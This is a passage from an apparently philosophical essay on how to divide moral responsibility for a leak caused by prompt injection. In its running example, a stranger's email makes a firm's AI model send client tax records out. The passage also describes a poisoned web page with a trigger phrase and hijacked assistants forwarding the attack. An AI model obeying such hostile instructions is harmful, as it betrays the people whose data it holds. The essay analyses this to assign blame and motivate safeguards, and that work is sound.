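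Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, propose doing without degrees of causation. If one act was more of a cause than another, some feature must make it so, such as raising the probability of the harm by more or being harder to replace. They would "cut out the middleman" and let that feature explain the difference in responsibility directly. If one company is more to blame because it released more of the pollution, we can say that it caused more pollution without also saying that it was more of a cause. Where the harm has no quantity, as with a death, we can point to something else that varies, such as how negligent each person was. They use their own paper as a test case, imagining that one author had the guiding idea, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. If someone asks who contributed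 most, it is sensible to ask first which kind of contribution they mean.

They also argue that no method can combine such features into a single overall ranking of causes. They treat necessity, sufficiency and each of the other features as one voter's ranking of the causes, and apply a theorem about combining voters' preferences that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. A method should work for any set of separate rankings. If every ranking puts x above y, the overall ranking should too. Whether x comes above y overall should not depend on where some third item stands. And no single ranking should always determine the overall one. Arrow showed that with three or more items to rank, no method can meet all these demands.

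This argument may prove too much. Moral responsibility also has several dimensions, as Kaiserman's account shows, so the same reasoning would seem to rule out ranking people by how morally responsible they are overall. Baron and colleagues answer that we do not usually combine legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility into one. That is true, but it does not solve the problem for moral responsibility alone. It may be better to accept that there might be no answer to whether the firm or the developer is more responsible overall, even when it is clear what each did wrong.

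*Degrees of Token Causality* (2026), by Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, is the most recent defence of degrees of causation. It draws on experiments in which people grade causes consistently. The grades do not just express uncertainty, because people sometimes report being completely confident that something was a weak cause. Science needs grades too. Someone with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped needs to know whether yesterday's exercise or this morning's insulin did more to lower it, and a list of everything that played some part would be little use. Illari and colleagues see no need for a single correct measure, since different measures can serve different purposes. But they agree with their opponents on the point that matters to the client, which is that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

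### Counting the changes

There is nevertheless a well-known formula for degrees of responsibility, and it is simple enough to try out on the inbox case. It comes from two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). If an act was not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it was, its degree is

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things one would have to change to reach a situation in which the outcome depends on the act. Suppose a candidate wins an election by eleven votes to none. One voter's choice makes no difference until five of the other voters switch, which brings the count to 6–5. So N is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility for the victory is 1/6. If the actual count is 6–5, N is 0 for each of the six winning voters, and each has a degree of 1.

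To apply this to the leak, let A mean that the outsider sends the attack and U that the employee, as user, runs the task. Let F mean that the developer has built in a filter that would catch the email, and C that the firm, as deployer, has added a confirmation step that would stop the file from going out. The harm H occurs when

H = A and U and not-F and not-C.

In the actual case, the attack and the task are present and both safeguards are absent. Changing any one of these four would have prevented the leak, so N is 0 for each of them, and every party scores 1.

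Now return to the two outsiders who send equally effective emails on the same morning, and suppose that the assistant reads both together. The harm occurs when

H = (A₁ or A₂) and U and not-F and not-C.

Removing either email changes nothing unless we also remove the other, so N is 1 for each email and each scores 1/2. The other three factors still score 1, because changing any one of them would have stopped both attacks.

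Finally, go back to one email, but suppose that the safeguards work only as a pair. Perhaps the filter marks suspicious emails and the confirmation step stops files from going out in response to marked ones. Then

H = A and U and not-(F and C).

Neither the filter nor the confirmation step would have prevented the harm without the other. N is therefore 1 for each omission, so each scores 1/2, while the attack and the task still score 1.

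| Situation | Each email | User's task | Missing filter | Missing confirmation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One email, either safeguard enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two emails, either safeguard enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One email, both safeguards needed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The formula does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so the scores in a situation need not add up to 1. The totals are 4, 4 and 3, counting both emails in the second row.

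It also does not measure moral responsibility, at least in any sense that would help the client. Any but-for cause scores 1, however innocent. In the first situation, the employee, who did nothing wrong, gets the same score as the thief. The client would too if we added the decision to hire the firm to the list of factors, since the leak would not have happened without that decision. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left intentions and possible alternative actions out of their definitions.

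The half scores are odder. In the two-email case, a thief's score falls from 1 to 1/2 because a stranger committed the same crime on the same morning. In the case where the safeguards work only as a pair, suppose the firm had added its confirmation step and the developer had still left out the filter. The leak would then have depended on the filter alone, and the developer's score would have risen from 1/2 to 1 because the firm was more careful, even though the developer had done nothing differently.

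Kaiserman makes essentially this objection. The formula gives A a score of 1 in One Assassin and Hardy Victim but a lower score in Two Assassins, which is the reverse of Kaiserman's own ranking. He suspects that the formula appeals to people because of the pie fallacy. Chockler and Halpern themselves accept that responsibility may seem more diffuse when a motion passes by 100 votes to 99 than when it passes by 1 to 0, although each winning voter scores 1 both times. If so, responsibility seems diluted because of the number of people involved, not because of how far each vote was from being decisive. The formula doesn't quite slice a pie, since the totals vary, but it can lower a wrongdoer's score simply because someone else also did wrong, which Zimmerman found objectionable.

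Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest another source for the intuition. When a thousand companies dump chemicals in a river, dumping comes to seem normal, and it is harder for each company to refrain. The difficulty of resisting a bad norm might partly excuse each company, but it would not excuse two thieves who had never heard of each other.

The scores also depend on how one describes the case. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) stresses that whether an act counts as a cause depends on the model, meaning a list of factors and rules for how they affect one another. Chockler and Halpern give the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model includes only who threw, each child scores 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Billy scores 0, and Suzy scores 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we may consider a situation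 in which Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws and misses. Likewise, if the assistant had opened one of the two emails and sent the file before opening the other, the second email might score 0. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model best describes what happened. That is fair, but the parties to a dispute may have reason to prefer different models.

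The formula is more helpful to someone who wants to prevent the next leak. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check how well a system would survive the failure of its parts. In the first situation, the scores of 1 mean that either safeguard would have been enough on its own. When the safeguards work only as a pair, the firm can see from the half scores that a confirmation step will be useless unless the developer also supplies the filter.

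### Adding what each party believed

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they believed before acting. It is the average of the person's degrees of responsibility in the situations they thought possible, weighted by the probability of each situation. If ten marksmen in a firing squad all shoot, and only one has a live bullet, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. But if no one knew who had the live bullet, and each thought there was a one in ten chance of having it, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

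Suppose that when the accountancy firm decided against a confirmation step, it thought there was a 3% chance that a hostile email would get past everything else. If one did, the firm's omission would score 1 for responsibility. If none did, there would be no leak and the score would be 0. The firm's degree of blame is the expected score, 0.03. The employee, who had never heard of prompt injection and saw no chance of a leak, has a degree of blame of 0, which is better than giving the employee the same score as the thief.

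Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be measured against the beliefs a person ought to have had. A doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has no blame relative to the doctor's actual beliefs. But if any competent doctor would have known of the danger and checked, the degree of blame is high. If the firm should have expected a 30% chance of a leak from the test results available to it, its degree of blame rises to 0.30. The formula does not determine which set of beliefs to use, and the client and the firm are likely to disagree about that.

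In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) includes the knowledge condition in the definition of responsibility. To be responsible for an outcome, an agent must have had control over the act, the act must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have believed that some other available act would have made the outcome less likely. Beckers's test for a cause refines the "necessary element of a sufficient set" test, and under it each assassin in Two Assassins is a cause of the death.

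A further clause covers agents who think the outcome will happen whatever they do. They are still responsible if they believed that acting differently would have made them less likely to cause the outcome, without making it more likely to happen. Without this clause, every member of a firing squad with live bullets could escape responsibility by being certain that the others would shoot. The clause also means that an attacker who sends an email to get records is not excused by being sure that a rival's email will get them anyway.

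Beckers turns this into a degree by comparing what the agent did with the best alternative. That is the act that the agent believed would make the outcome least likely or, if several are equal in that respect, the one least likely to cause it. For an agent who meets the conditions, the degree is

d = (increase in the probability of the outcome) + α × (increase in the probability of causing it),

where the probabilities are the agent's own, α is a weight that says how much the second part matters, and the second part counts as zero if it is negative. Imagine that in Two Assassins one of the killers is known to be reliable and the other almost always loses his nerve. The reliable one expects to be the only person shooting, and so believes that his shot makes a large difference. The nervous one expects V to die anyway. This time both shoot, and Beckers's formula makes the reliable assassin more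 responsible. One may doubt that verdict, but it does not involve the pie fallacy, because it depends on what each assassin expected and not on how guilty the other one was.

Beckers designed the definition to apply to AI systems, and counts such a system as having control whenever it acts through the correct operation of its program. The assistant in the inbox case would easily meet that condition. This kind of control is much less demanding than the kind Porter and colleagues have in mind when they deny that an AI system can choose not to act as it does. Beckers does not offer it as a solution to the problem of free will.

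The employee is not responsible for the leak, since they did not believe that asking for help with the mail made a leak more likely. The firm is responsible if it believed that a confirmation step would have lowered the risk. As written, though, the definition uses the agent's actual beliefs, so a firm that had never considered the matter would not be responsible unless we replaced its beliefs with the ones it should have had.

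Now suppose the firm thought a confirmation step would cut the chance of a leak from 3% to zero, and the outsider thought the email had a 3% chance of working and that there would be no leak without it. Both parties get a degree of 0.03 + 0.03α. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame also gives them equal scores, of 0.03 each. Beckers would not say that they are equally to blame, because he treats responsibility as a precondition for blame. To judge blame, we would also need to know how bad the outcome was and how much of a burden it would have been for each party to act differently. The outsider could have avoided the leak with no effort by not sending the email, whereas a confirmation step takes up staff time every day. Neither formula takes into account that the outsider was trying to cause the leak, while the firm hoped it would never happen.

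## Does a longer causal chain mean less responsibility?

The developer in the inbox case finished training its model long before the leak, and the firm, the employee and the outsider all had to act in between. The developer may therefore tell the client that it was too far from the leak to bear much responsibility.

"Far" could mean several things. Many steps or a lot of time may have separated the developer's work from the leak. The links may have been weak, with each event making the next only slightly more likely. The developer may have had little chance of foreseeing the result. Or other people may have made choices in between. These often occur together, but they don't have to. A parcel bomb can spend a week in the post and pass through a dozen sorting offices while its sender remains almost sure that it will go off. A careless remark can immediately start a fight that nobody could have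 predicted.

### Counting the steps

The number of steps in a causal chain depends on how finely we describe it. We could count two steps, in which the outsider sent an email and the assistant sent back the records. We could add the mail server, the software that combined the email with the firm's instructions, and the commands to open and send the file. If we also counted every token the model produced, there would be hundreds of steps. If each step reduced the outsider's responsibility, describing the same theft in more detail would make the outsider less responsible.

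Counting only human decisions would be less arbitrary, but these can be subdivided too. The outsider's theft is the same whether one owner approved the assistant or five managers approved it in turn. Anyone who counts this way is also claiming that other people's choices matter, rather than the length of the chain, and that claim needs its own argument.

Psychologists have found a similar confusion about physical distance. We often have more direct information about strangers who are nearby, belong to the same group as them or are better able to help them. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann ran five experiments that separated these factors from distance, and distance itself made no difference to how obliged people felt to help. A duty to help is not the same as blame for a harm, but causal distance, like physical distance, comes with other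 factors that matter more.

### The same theft with a long delay

We can test whether a longer causal chain reduces responsibility by comparing variants A and C of the inbox case. In A, the leak follows soon after the outsider's email. In C, the planter acts years before the leak, and the developer, the firm and the person who innocently uses the trigger phrase all act in between. If length reduced responsibility, the planter would be less responsible than everyone else in C, including the person who typed the phrase, and hardly anyone would accept that.

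But the variants differ in more than the length of the chain. The planter in C may never have heard of the firm, and could not be sure that the developer would collect the page. To isolate length, suppose that both thieves want tax records from any accountancy firm, that each thinks the plan has a 3% chance of working, and that both succeed. It is then hard to find a reason to blame the planter less. If we are inclined to blame the planter less in the original version, it is probably because that planter had less idea what would happen.

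The delay may even count against the planter. The outsider has perhaps an hour to regret the email and warn the firm, while the planter has years to tell the developer about the page and does nothing. A planter who has reformed in the meantime may deserve gentler treatment, but still has to explain why they never warned the developer.

### Probability and foresight

These cases suggest that length matters only because longer chains tend to make a result less probable and harder to foresee. Here is an example with invented numbers. Once a hostile email has arrived, suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the assistant reads it, a 0.9 chance that it then obeys, and a 0.9 chance that the firm's mail system then lets the file out. The chance of a leak is

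0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

If a chain has ten links, and each has a 0.9 probability of holding when the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.35. Adding links lowers the probability if each new link might fail, but adding any number of links that never fail makes no difference. A single link with a probability of 0.03 is also much less likely to hold than this whole chain of ten. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to what anyone should have expected.

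These probabilities apply before the event. Once the client's records are lost, every step in the chain has happened, and each party contributed to the result, however unlikely it was beforehand. A low probability can still be relevant to what a party could foresee and how reckless it was to go ahead.

People seem to judge roughly this way. In *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment*, Engelmann and Waldmann report three experiments, with 1,302 participants in total, that varied the number of events between an action and its outcome and the strength of the links. Participants judged more leniently when the chain was longer or the links were weaker, and the crucial factor was the outcome's foreseeability. The effects of proximity were small once they controlled for factors that earlier studies had confounded with it, but knowledge that the causal links existed made a substantial difference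 to judgments of responsibility.

*The role of causal representations in moral judgment* (Engelmann, 2022) offers a possible explanation. A causal chain can make an action seem less strongly connected to a harm than a direct link would. Observers then infer that the agent was less able to foresee the harm, and judge the agent less harshly. If that is right, the chain's length should matter much less to observers who already know what the agent expected. When a developer has measured how often attacks succeed, observers have little reason to use its place in the chain to guess what it foresaw.

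People's judgments could be mistaken. But the intuition that distant parties are less responsible may really be about what those parties knew, and that should concern anyone who relies on it.

The best reply to this view appeals to other people's choices. Suppose a developer is as sure that somebody will use its model to steal as a thief is that their own theft will succeed. Foresight and probability are the same in both cases, yet the developer does not seem responsible in the way the thief is. An obvious difference is that someone other than the developer decides to steal. So distance may matter morally in a way that probability and foresight don't capture.

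I think this is partly right, but it does not rescue length.

A single decision by a thief would make the whole difference, however many mechanical steps surrounded it. The thief also wants the theft to happen and the developer does not, which may explain much of the contrast. In variant C, the people who act between the planter and the leak don't know what they are contributing to, so their choices don't relieve the planter of responsibility. Only a choice made with knowledge of the harm could plausibly relieve someone earlier in the chain, and whether it does so doesn't depend on the chain's length.

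### Instigators, executors and whoever came last

*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) tested a chain in which a person in the middle makes a knowing choice. Ninety people in Britain read about Adam, who instructs Ben to attack a woman. Ben does so, and she dies. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave Ben an average of 89.9 for causal responsibility and Adam 75.0. For blame, the averages were 91.0 and 83.4. Ben, who was nearer the harm, was rated higher on both, but not by much. Each pair of averages adds up to far more than 100, so participants who could rate the men freely did not divide a fixed amount of responsibility or blame between them.

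In another of the studies, with 136 participants, Cheung and colleagues varied what each man intended. When Adam had wanted Veronica dead, the average ratings for causal responsibility were 88.9 for Adam and 91.8 for Ben, which was not a statistically significant difference. Their blame ratings were almost identical. When Adam had only told Ben to "rough up" Veronica, the gap in causal responsibility was much larger, with 80.3 for Adam and 95.4 for Ben. Ben's own intention did not affect the gap. This suggests that an attacker would gain little leniency by acting through others, since both the outsider and the planter intend the theft.

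The remaining study lengthened the causal chain for half of its 99 participants, who read that Veronica survived the attack with a damaged leg and later died in a fall caused by the injury. They rated both men less causally responsible and less deserving of punishment than the other participants did, but not significantly less blameworthy. The difference in causal responsibility only just reached statistical significance, and the average ratings for both men stayed above 75. Participants also thought the death was much less foreseeable in the longer version, so the study cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of foreseeability.

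People sometimes name whoever acted last as the cause, even if the last act was just like the one before it. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, gave each of 2,022 people one of 18 versions of a story. In it, two colleagues log in to their company's central computer. Nobody knows that the computer reacts when two people are logged in at once, for example by sending an empty email. When the colleagues logged in at the same moment, 81.5% of participants said that both had caused the email. When one logged in after the other, only 39.5% said both, and 43.9% chose the later one alone.

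Breaking a rule affected participants' judgments more than the order of the logins did. In some versions, only Alice was allowed to log in during the morning, so that Zoe would be free to answer the phone, but Zoe logged in anyway. When both logged in at the same time, 74 of 92 participants named Zoe as the only cause, although the rule had nothing to do with the email. Even when Zoe logged in first and Alice second, 62.7% named Zoe and only 14.7% named Alice.

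*Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) found something similar. Participants were more likely to call a speeding driver the primary cause of an accident if he was speeding to hide cocaine than if he was speeding to hide an anniversary present for his parents, even though the worse motive did not change what his car did.

These results should worry the accountancy firm's employee, who acts shortly before the leak. If the employee had also broken an unrelated rule, such as one about which days staff may work from home, colleagues might be quick to call the employee the cause. People who call one party the "real" or "immediate" cause may already have decided whom to blame.

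Acting earlier can also increase responsibility, if it gives someone influence over what others do. *Responsibility for influencing others*, by Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, reports three experiments with 50 people each. In one, some members of a five-person club advised others before a vote. Participants gave the advisers an average of 8.29 out of 10 for responsibility for the result, compared with 7.14 for the people they advised and 7.32 for members who voted independently, although everyone had one vote. In another, members could influence others only by having their votes seen. Those whose votes were visible were rated 8.34 if they knew this and 7.90 if they did not. The differences are modest, and voting in a club is very different from training a model, but the results are evidence against the idea that people always assign less responsibility to someone earlier in the causal chain.

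### Rare in each case, nearly certain overall

A developer can be remote from every particular leak and still be almost sure that leaks will happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack on an assistant succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and that attackers make 50 million attempts on assistants built on the developer's model. The expected number of harms is

50,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 500.

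The developer can be 99.999% confident that any one attempt will fail. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

The expected number of leaks is 500 even if the attempts are not independent, but the near-certainty of at least one depends on how the attempts are related. If they came in 500 batches of 100,000 identical emails, and each batch succeeded or failed as a whole, the chance of any leak would be only about 0.5%, though a successful batch would cause 100,000 leaks. Real attacks fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A developer that regularly sees different attacks succeed in its own tests has little reason to expect a year with no victims.

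Manufacturers have long faced this situation. Simons's *Negligence* uses a stylised version of the Ford Pinto case, which involved a car with a vulnerable fuel tank. Strengthening the tanks of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $11 each and prevent 180 deaths from burns, or about one for every 69,000 vehicles, along with many serious injuries. Almost every owner would be fine without the stronger tank, but a manufacturer with these figures would know roughly how many people would die.

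Some chains also branch, so more steps mean more victims. *When Small Acts Scale* (2025) gives a mathematical model of responsibility for acts that spread through a network. The model depends on r = bαq, where b reflects how many people each act reaches, α the context in which they meet it, and q how easily they can pass it on. As the chain grows, the expected responsibility for later effects levels off if r is below 1, grows steadily if r is 1, and grows by more with each step if r is above 1.

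The same arithmetic applies when an email makes a hijacked assistant forward the hostile text to other firms. If each hijacked assistant writes to 20 firms with similar assistants, and 3% of those emails work, each leak leads on average to 0.6 more. One original email then causes an expected 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5 leaks. If each assistant writes to 50 firms, each leak leads on average to 1.5 more, and the fifth round of forwarding alone causes an expected 7.6 leaks. Each round is further removed from the outsider who sent the first email, but it adds to the number of victims that outsider is responsible for.

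Experiments on spreading behaviour suggest that people hold the person who started it responsible. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,777 participants. Participants traced the cause of a harm back through a chain of people's actions to the second degree of separation, and assigned blame accordingly. They also took account of points where the chain branched, and blamed the initiator more when the spread led to worse consequences. In five earlier studies with 945 participants, Kardos, Leidner and Lickel (2024), in *The responsibility of setting a bad example*, found that people blamed wrongdoers for what their imitators did, to the extent that the imitators had copied them. This finding doesn't apply straightforwardly to the researcher in variant D, who published the attack as a warning and had not attacked anyone.

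### From the total to one client

Foreseeing a harm doesn't normally require knowing who the victim will be. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road can't tell which car they will hit, but the driver of that car has as much reason to complain as if the brick had been meant for them. Similarly, a developer that expects 500 leaks can foresee the kind of harm each victim suffers, even if it can truthfully tell the client that it didn't know they would be one of the victims.

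It does not follow that the developer is at fault. Hospitals and airlines also know that they will occasionally kill someone, yet we would not want them all to close. Helmreich and Pritchard, in *Against the Odds*, call such organisations "aggregative agents" and ask how anyone could tell whether they are taking care not to cause injuries that are statistically certain to occur.

They argue that a low probability of harm is not enough to show that a company took care. They imagine a bus company whose brakes fail in a rare combination of weather conditions. Safer brakes would be so expensive that a standard comparison of costs and risks allows the company to keep the old ones. The company then buys a car service, discovers that the occasional bus crash brings the service customers, and starts to hope for crashes. A second bus company has the same brakes, but its board refuses to listen when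 its researchers say they may have found a free replacement. In both cases the probability of a crash is as low as before, but neither company is trying to prevent one. So a developer that tells the client the risk was only one in 100,000 has not shown that it took care.

A good overall record also does not settle what an organisation owes to one person. Helmreich and Pritchard describe a surgeon who takes a pill that prevents tiredness but causes a two-second blackout about once a week. The pill reduces the total harm she does, but they say she would still be negligent towards a patient she injured during a blackout. This is disputable, because patients who did not know when the blackouts would come might prefer her to take the pill. But if Helmreich and Pritchard are right, a developer cannot answer the client just by showing that its assistants leak fewer files than human clerks do.

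They propose measuring how remote a harm is by how much would have to go wrong for it to happen. The bus company could fit brakes that fail in half as many kinds of weather, or install a warning system that detects dangerous weather and stops the bus safely. Even if the two options led to the same number of crashes, a crash would be surprising only with the warning system. In the inbox case, training that halves the rate at which a model obeys hostile emails is like the better brakes, because thefts still happen occasionally without anything breaking. A block on sending files to unknown addresses is like the warning system, because a thief can succeed only if the block fails.

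A harm can also become less remote as people learn more. Helmreich and Pritchard no longer count a safeguard's failure as remote once it happens at a regular and predictable rate, and they think the organisation then has to revise the safeguard. This standard is demanding for developers that measure how often attacks get past their defences.

It may also direct effort to the wrong place. A client would surely prefer an assistant whose training lets it leak once in ten million attempts to one with a dedicated block that fails once in a thousand. Helmreich and Pritchard accept that lowering the odds might sometimes prevent more harm, and they do not claim that their kind of precaution is always morally best. Still, their measure fits the inbox case better than a count of steps or years. The developer did its work long before the theft and never dealt with the client, but the theft required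 nothing unusual to happen to its model, only that someone send it a well-written email.

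## Does the attacker's deliberate wrong relieve the others?

Sending that email was a crime, and the outsider did it deliberately. The firm and the developer may tell the client that this relieves them of responsibility, whatever they did beforehand. Courts have long accepted a version of this defence.

### The argument from free choice

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the doctrine its standard statement, whose wording Kaiserman (2021) discusses in *Against Accomplice Liability*. They hold that a "free, deliberate and informed" act by one person breaks the causal connection between what someone else did earlier and the harm. A clerk who empties the safe at gunpoint does not act freely. The employee in variant A is not informed, because they don't know the hostile email exists. The outsider's act meets all three conditions.

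Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action*, quotes another legal scholar, Glanville Williams, who wrote that the later wrongdoer "replaces" the earlier one as the responsible actor. Taken literally, this is the pie fallacy again, but there is a better argument for the doctrine. Sanford Kadish set it out in 1985, without endorsing it, to explain why criminal law treats people who help a criminal differently from the criminal. Capps (2020), in *Accomplice Liability*, breaks Kadish's reasoning into steps, which we can adapt to the inbox case:

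1. The outsider is morally responsible for sending the email.
2. People are morally responsible for an act only if they chose it freely.
3. If someone chose an act freely, earlier events did not determine it.
4. If earlier events did not determine an act, nothing caused it.
5. So nothing the firm did caused the outsider to send the email.
6. The firm caused the leak only if it caused the outsider to send the email.
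7. So the firm did not cause the leak, and is not responsible for it.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects step 3, because he thinks a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it. Capps is not convinced by Moore's defence, but thinks the argument fails whoever is right about free will. "Caused" can mean either completely caused or partly caused. A free choice may have no complete cause, but it always has partial ones, such as the person's parents having conceived them. Being a partial cause is enough for responsibility. A murderer who presses the pedal of a killing machine is only a partial cause of the death, since the rest of the machine has to work too. So if "caused" means "completely caused", step 6 is false, and if it means "partly caused", step 4 is false.

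Step 6 has another fault in the inbox case. Kadish was thinking of people who persuade or help a criminal, and who affect the victim only through what the criminal then chooses to do. The firm didn't persuade the outsider to do anything, but it gave the assistant access to the client files and let it send them out, which mattered after the email had arrived. Even if nothing could cause a free choice, the firm's decision would still have helped turn a hostile email into a leak.

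The doctrine also has strange results when the earlier party is plainly guilty. In Capps's example, Peter commits theft if he programs a drone to take Violet's wallet. But if Alice pays Peter to take the wallet by hand, the doctrine implies that she has not committed theft, because Peter's free choice comes between her payment and the taking. Courts then need a separate rule about accomplices to convict her. Capps also recalls that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accused President Truman of committing massacres by ordering the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Critics objected to the word "massacres", but Capps knows of none who seriously replied that Truman was innocent because a pilot had dropped each bomb.

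Another problem is that the doctrine depends on the order of events. In variant C, the planter puts the hostile text on a web page before the developer collects it. The doctrine cannot relieve the developer, because no free and informed wrong comes after the developer's work. Yet the planter is as guilty as the outsider in variant A. If an attacker's guilt relieved others, it should not matter whether the attacker acted before or after them.

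### A bomb, a second enemy and a bolt of lightning

There still seems to be something right about the doctrine, and three cases from Kaiserman help to identify it. In the first, A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse, and the explosion kills V. In the second, the fuse goes out, but B, another enemy of V's who happens to be passing, relights it. A seems much less responsible for V's death here than in the first case. In the third, the fuse goes out and a bolt of lightning relights it. A again seems less responsible, and for similar reasons, although nobody else has done anything wrong, so B's guilt cannot be what lowers A's responsibility in the second case.

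Zimmerman suggested that other people's acts often lower our responsibility because they are hard to foresee. Kaiserman replies that V's death was equally foreseeable in all three cases, and only the way it happened was surprising. Someone who shoots a person dead without knowing that the gun fires bullets electrically is just as responsible for the death. Kaiserman thinks A's responsibility varies with how much A contributed. In the first case, lighting the fuse was enough to kill V under normal conditions, but in the other two something unusual also had to happen. A's character is no better in those two cases, since A lit the fuse with the same intention each time.

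Kaiserman uses the same idea to explain what judges mean by a break in the chain of causation, which is that the earlier act left the person who acted later with a reasonable alternative. If D threatens to kill P unless P injures V, D has caused the injury. If D only hands P a knife and P injures V, P could reasonably have done something else, so D only contributed to the injury. Shakespeare's Iago, who lies to Othello until Othello kills his wife, is a hard case because it is unclear how far Othello could have acted otherwise. On this account, a break in the chain shows only that the earlier act was not enough by itself, so the person who did it can still be partially responsible.

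The outsider had an easy alternative, which was to send nothing, so the firm did not cause the leak by itself. But we can run the lightning test on the firm as well. Suppose that an honest client's email happened, by pure chance, to contain wording that made the assistant send the tax records to a stranger. The firm would have contributed just as much to this leak as to the theft. If it would owe the client an explanation for the accident, it cannot avoid giving one for the theft just by pointing out that the thief was wicked. (It might have a different explanation to give, since reasonable precautions against accidents and against thieves are not always the same.)

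### Stringer and Omar

Blomberg argues that when one person leads another to cause harm, the second person's free choice need not reduce the first person's blame at all. Blomberg compares two cases in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In the first, Stringer shoots at Mouzone, knowing the shot has a 0.8 probability of killing him, and it does. In the second, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, but Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth to get Mouzone killed, knowing there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will take revenge and succeed. Omar could resist the desire for revenge but freely decides to kill Mouzone.

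Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer in the second case, but thinks he is as much to blame for the killing as in the first. Stringer directly controls only the movements of his own body, which are those of his finger in the first case and of his lips and tongue in the second. He is to blame for the movement because he intended and foresaw that it would lead to Mouzone's death. If the death then happens in roughly the way he intended, he is to blame for that too. Omar, unlike a gun, is also fully to blame, but this makes no difference to Stringer's blame.

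Blomberg argues that Stringer's responsibility depends on whether he could foresee the result. Using a person instead of a bullet does not change this if the probability is 0.8 either way, even though Omar might have gone home if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. Similarly, a killer who uses a long and delicate chain reaction is still responsible, even though it could have failed in many ways.

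The argument assumes that people can be to blame for results partly outside their control. Anyone who rejects it for that reason would also have to deny that Stringer is to blame for the death when he fires the gun himself.

Blomberg accepts that the doctrine may be good policy for courts, which can rarely be sure what the earlier person foresaw. If Stringer had instead forged evidence that Mouzone was the murderer, an American court could convict him of instigating the killing. A lie is good evidence of what Stringer was trying to do. But he could have the same intention and foresight when telling the truth, and these are what matter morally.

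Unlike Stringer, neither the firm nor the developer wants the theft, but part of Blomberg's argument still applies to them. If another person's free choice always blocked responsibility, Stringer would not be responsible. He is, so the outsider's free choice cannot be enough to clear the firm. The reason for blaming Stringer is his ill will towards the victim. The firm has none, so if it is to blame, it must be for a failure of care.

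On negligence, Blomberg says only that a person can plausibly be responsible for someone else's free wrongdoing that they carelessly brought about, though less than fully to blame for it. In one of his examples, Mouzone's bodyguard falls asleep at his post, and somebody kills Mouzone. It would be natural to tell the bodyguard that it was his fault.

A defender of the doctrine can reasonably reply that we are usually entitled to assume other people will obey the law, and that daily life would be impossible if we had to guard against every crime someone might commit. If you leave a ladder in your garden and a burglar uses it to climb into your neighbour's house, you are hardly to blame, even if you could have imagined it happening. The bodyguard is different because his job was to stop killers.

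### The decorator and the thief

In 1948 the English Court of Appeal decided a case of this kind, *Stansbie v Troman*. A decorator, alone in a customer's house, went out to get wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. While he was away, a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, but the court held the decorator liable. He had a duty to take care of the house if he went out, and he had that duty because of the danger of thieves.

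This reasoning makes moral sense too. A person whose task is to guard against a wrong cannot excuse their failure by pointing out that someone committed it. An unlocked door leads to a theft only if somebody chooses to steal. If that choice always excused the person who left the door unlocked, nobody could be blamed for a theft that followed from their own failure to lock up, and it would be odd to entrust anyone with the task.

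Unlike the owner of the ladder, the decorator had taken on such a task, because the householder left the house in his care and was not there to lock the door. The task also limits what he has to answer for. Suppose the thief found a letter in the house and used it to blackmail the householder's sister. The decorator should have kept the thief out, but protecting the sister's secrets was hardly the purpose of locking the door.

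The accountancy firm is in the decorator's position. Clients hand over their tax records trusting the firm to keep them from strangers, and can't protect the records themselves after that. The firm also created the opening by giving an assistant that reads mail from strangers access to the files. The same is true in variant B, where the thief is on the staff, because confidentiality includes keeping records from employees who have no legitimate reason to see them. Cline's position was worse than the decorator's, because Khan had already warned it about the opening.

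A developer's responsibility depends largely on what it has offered to do. If it releases a model with a clear warning not to let the model read strangers' messages while it has access to secrets, the developer is like a company that makes bedroom doors, one of which a customer has fitted at the front of the house. But if it sells the model for handling mail and tells customers that it has trained the model to ignore hostile instructions, it is more like a locksmith, because the purpose of that training is to stop people like the outsider, and the firm cannot retrain the model itself. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests because some users will try to misuse them, so when a jailbreak works, the developer cannot excuse the failure by saying that the user was trying to misuse the model.

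A developer can take on the task of making its model harder to fool without promising to do it. If it knows that firms will use the model for mail and that nobody else can make the model harder to fool, it has a reason to do so whether or not it has promised anything. Holding developers to their promises is therefore less unfair to conscientious ones than it may seem, since a developer that promised nothing can still have this task.

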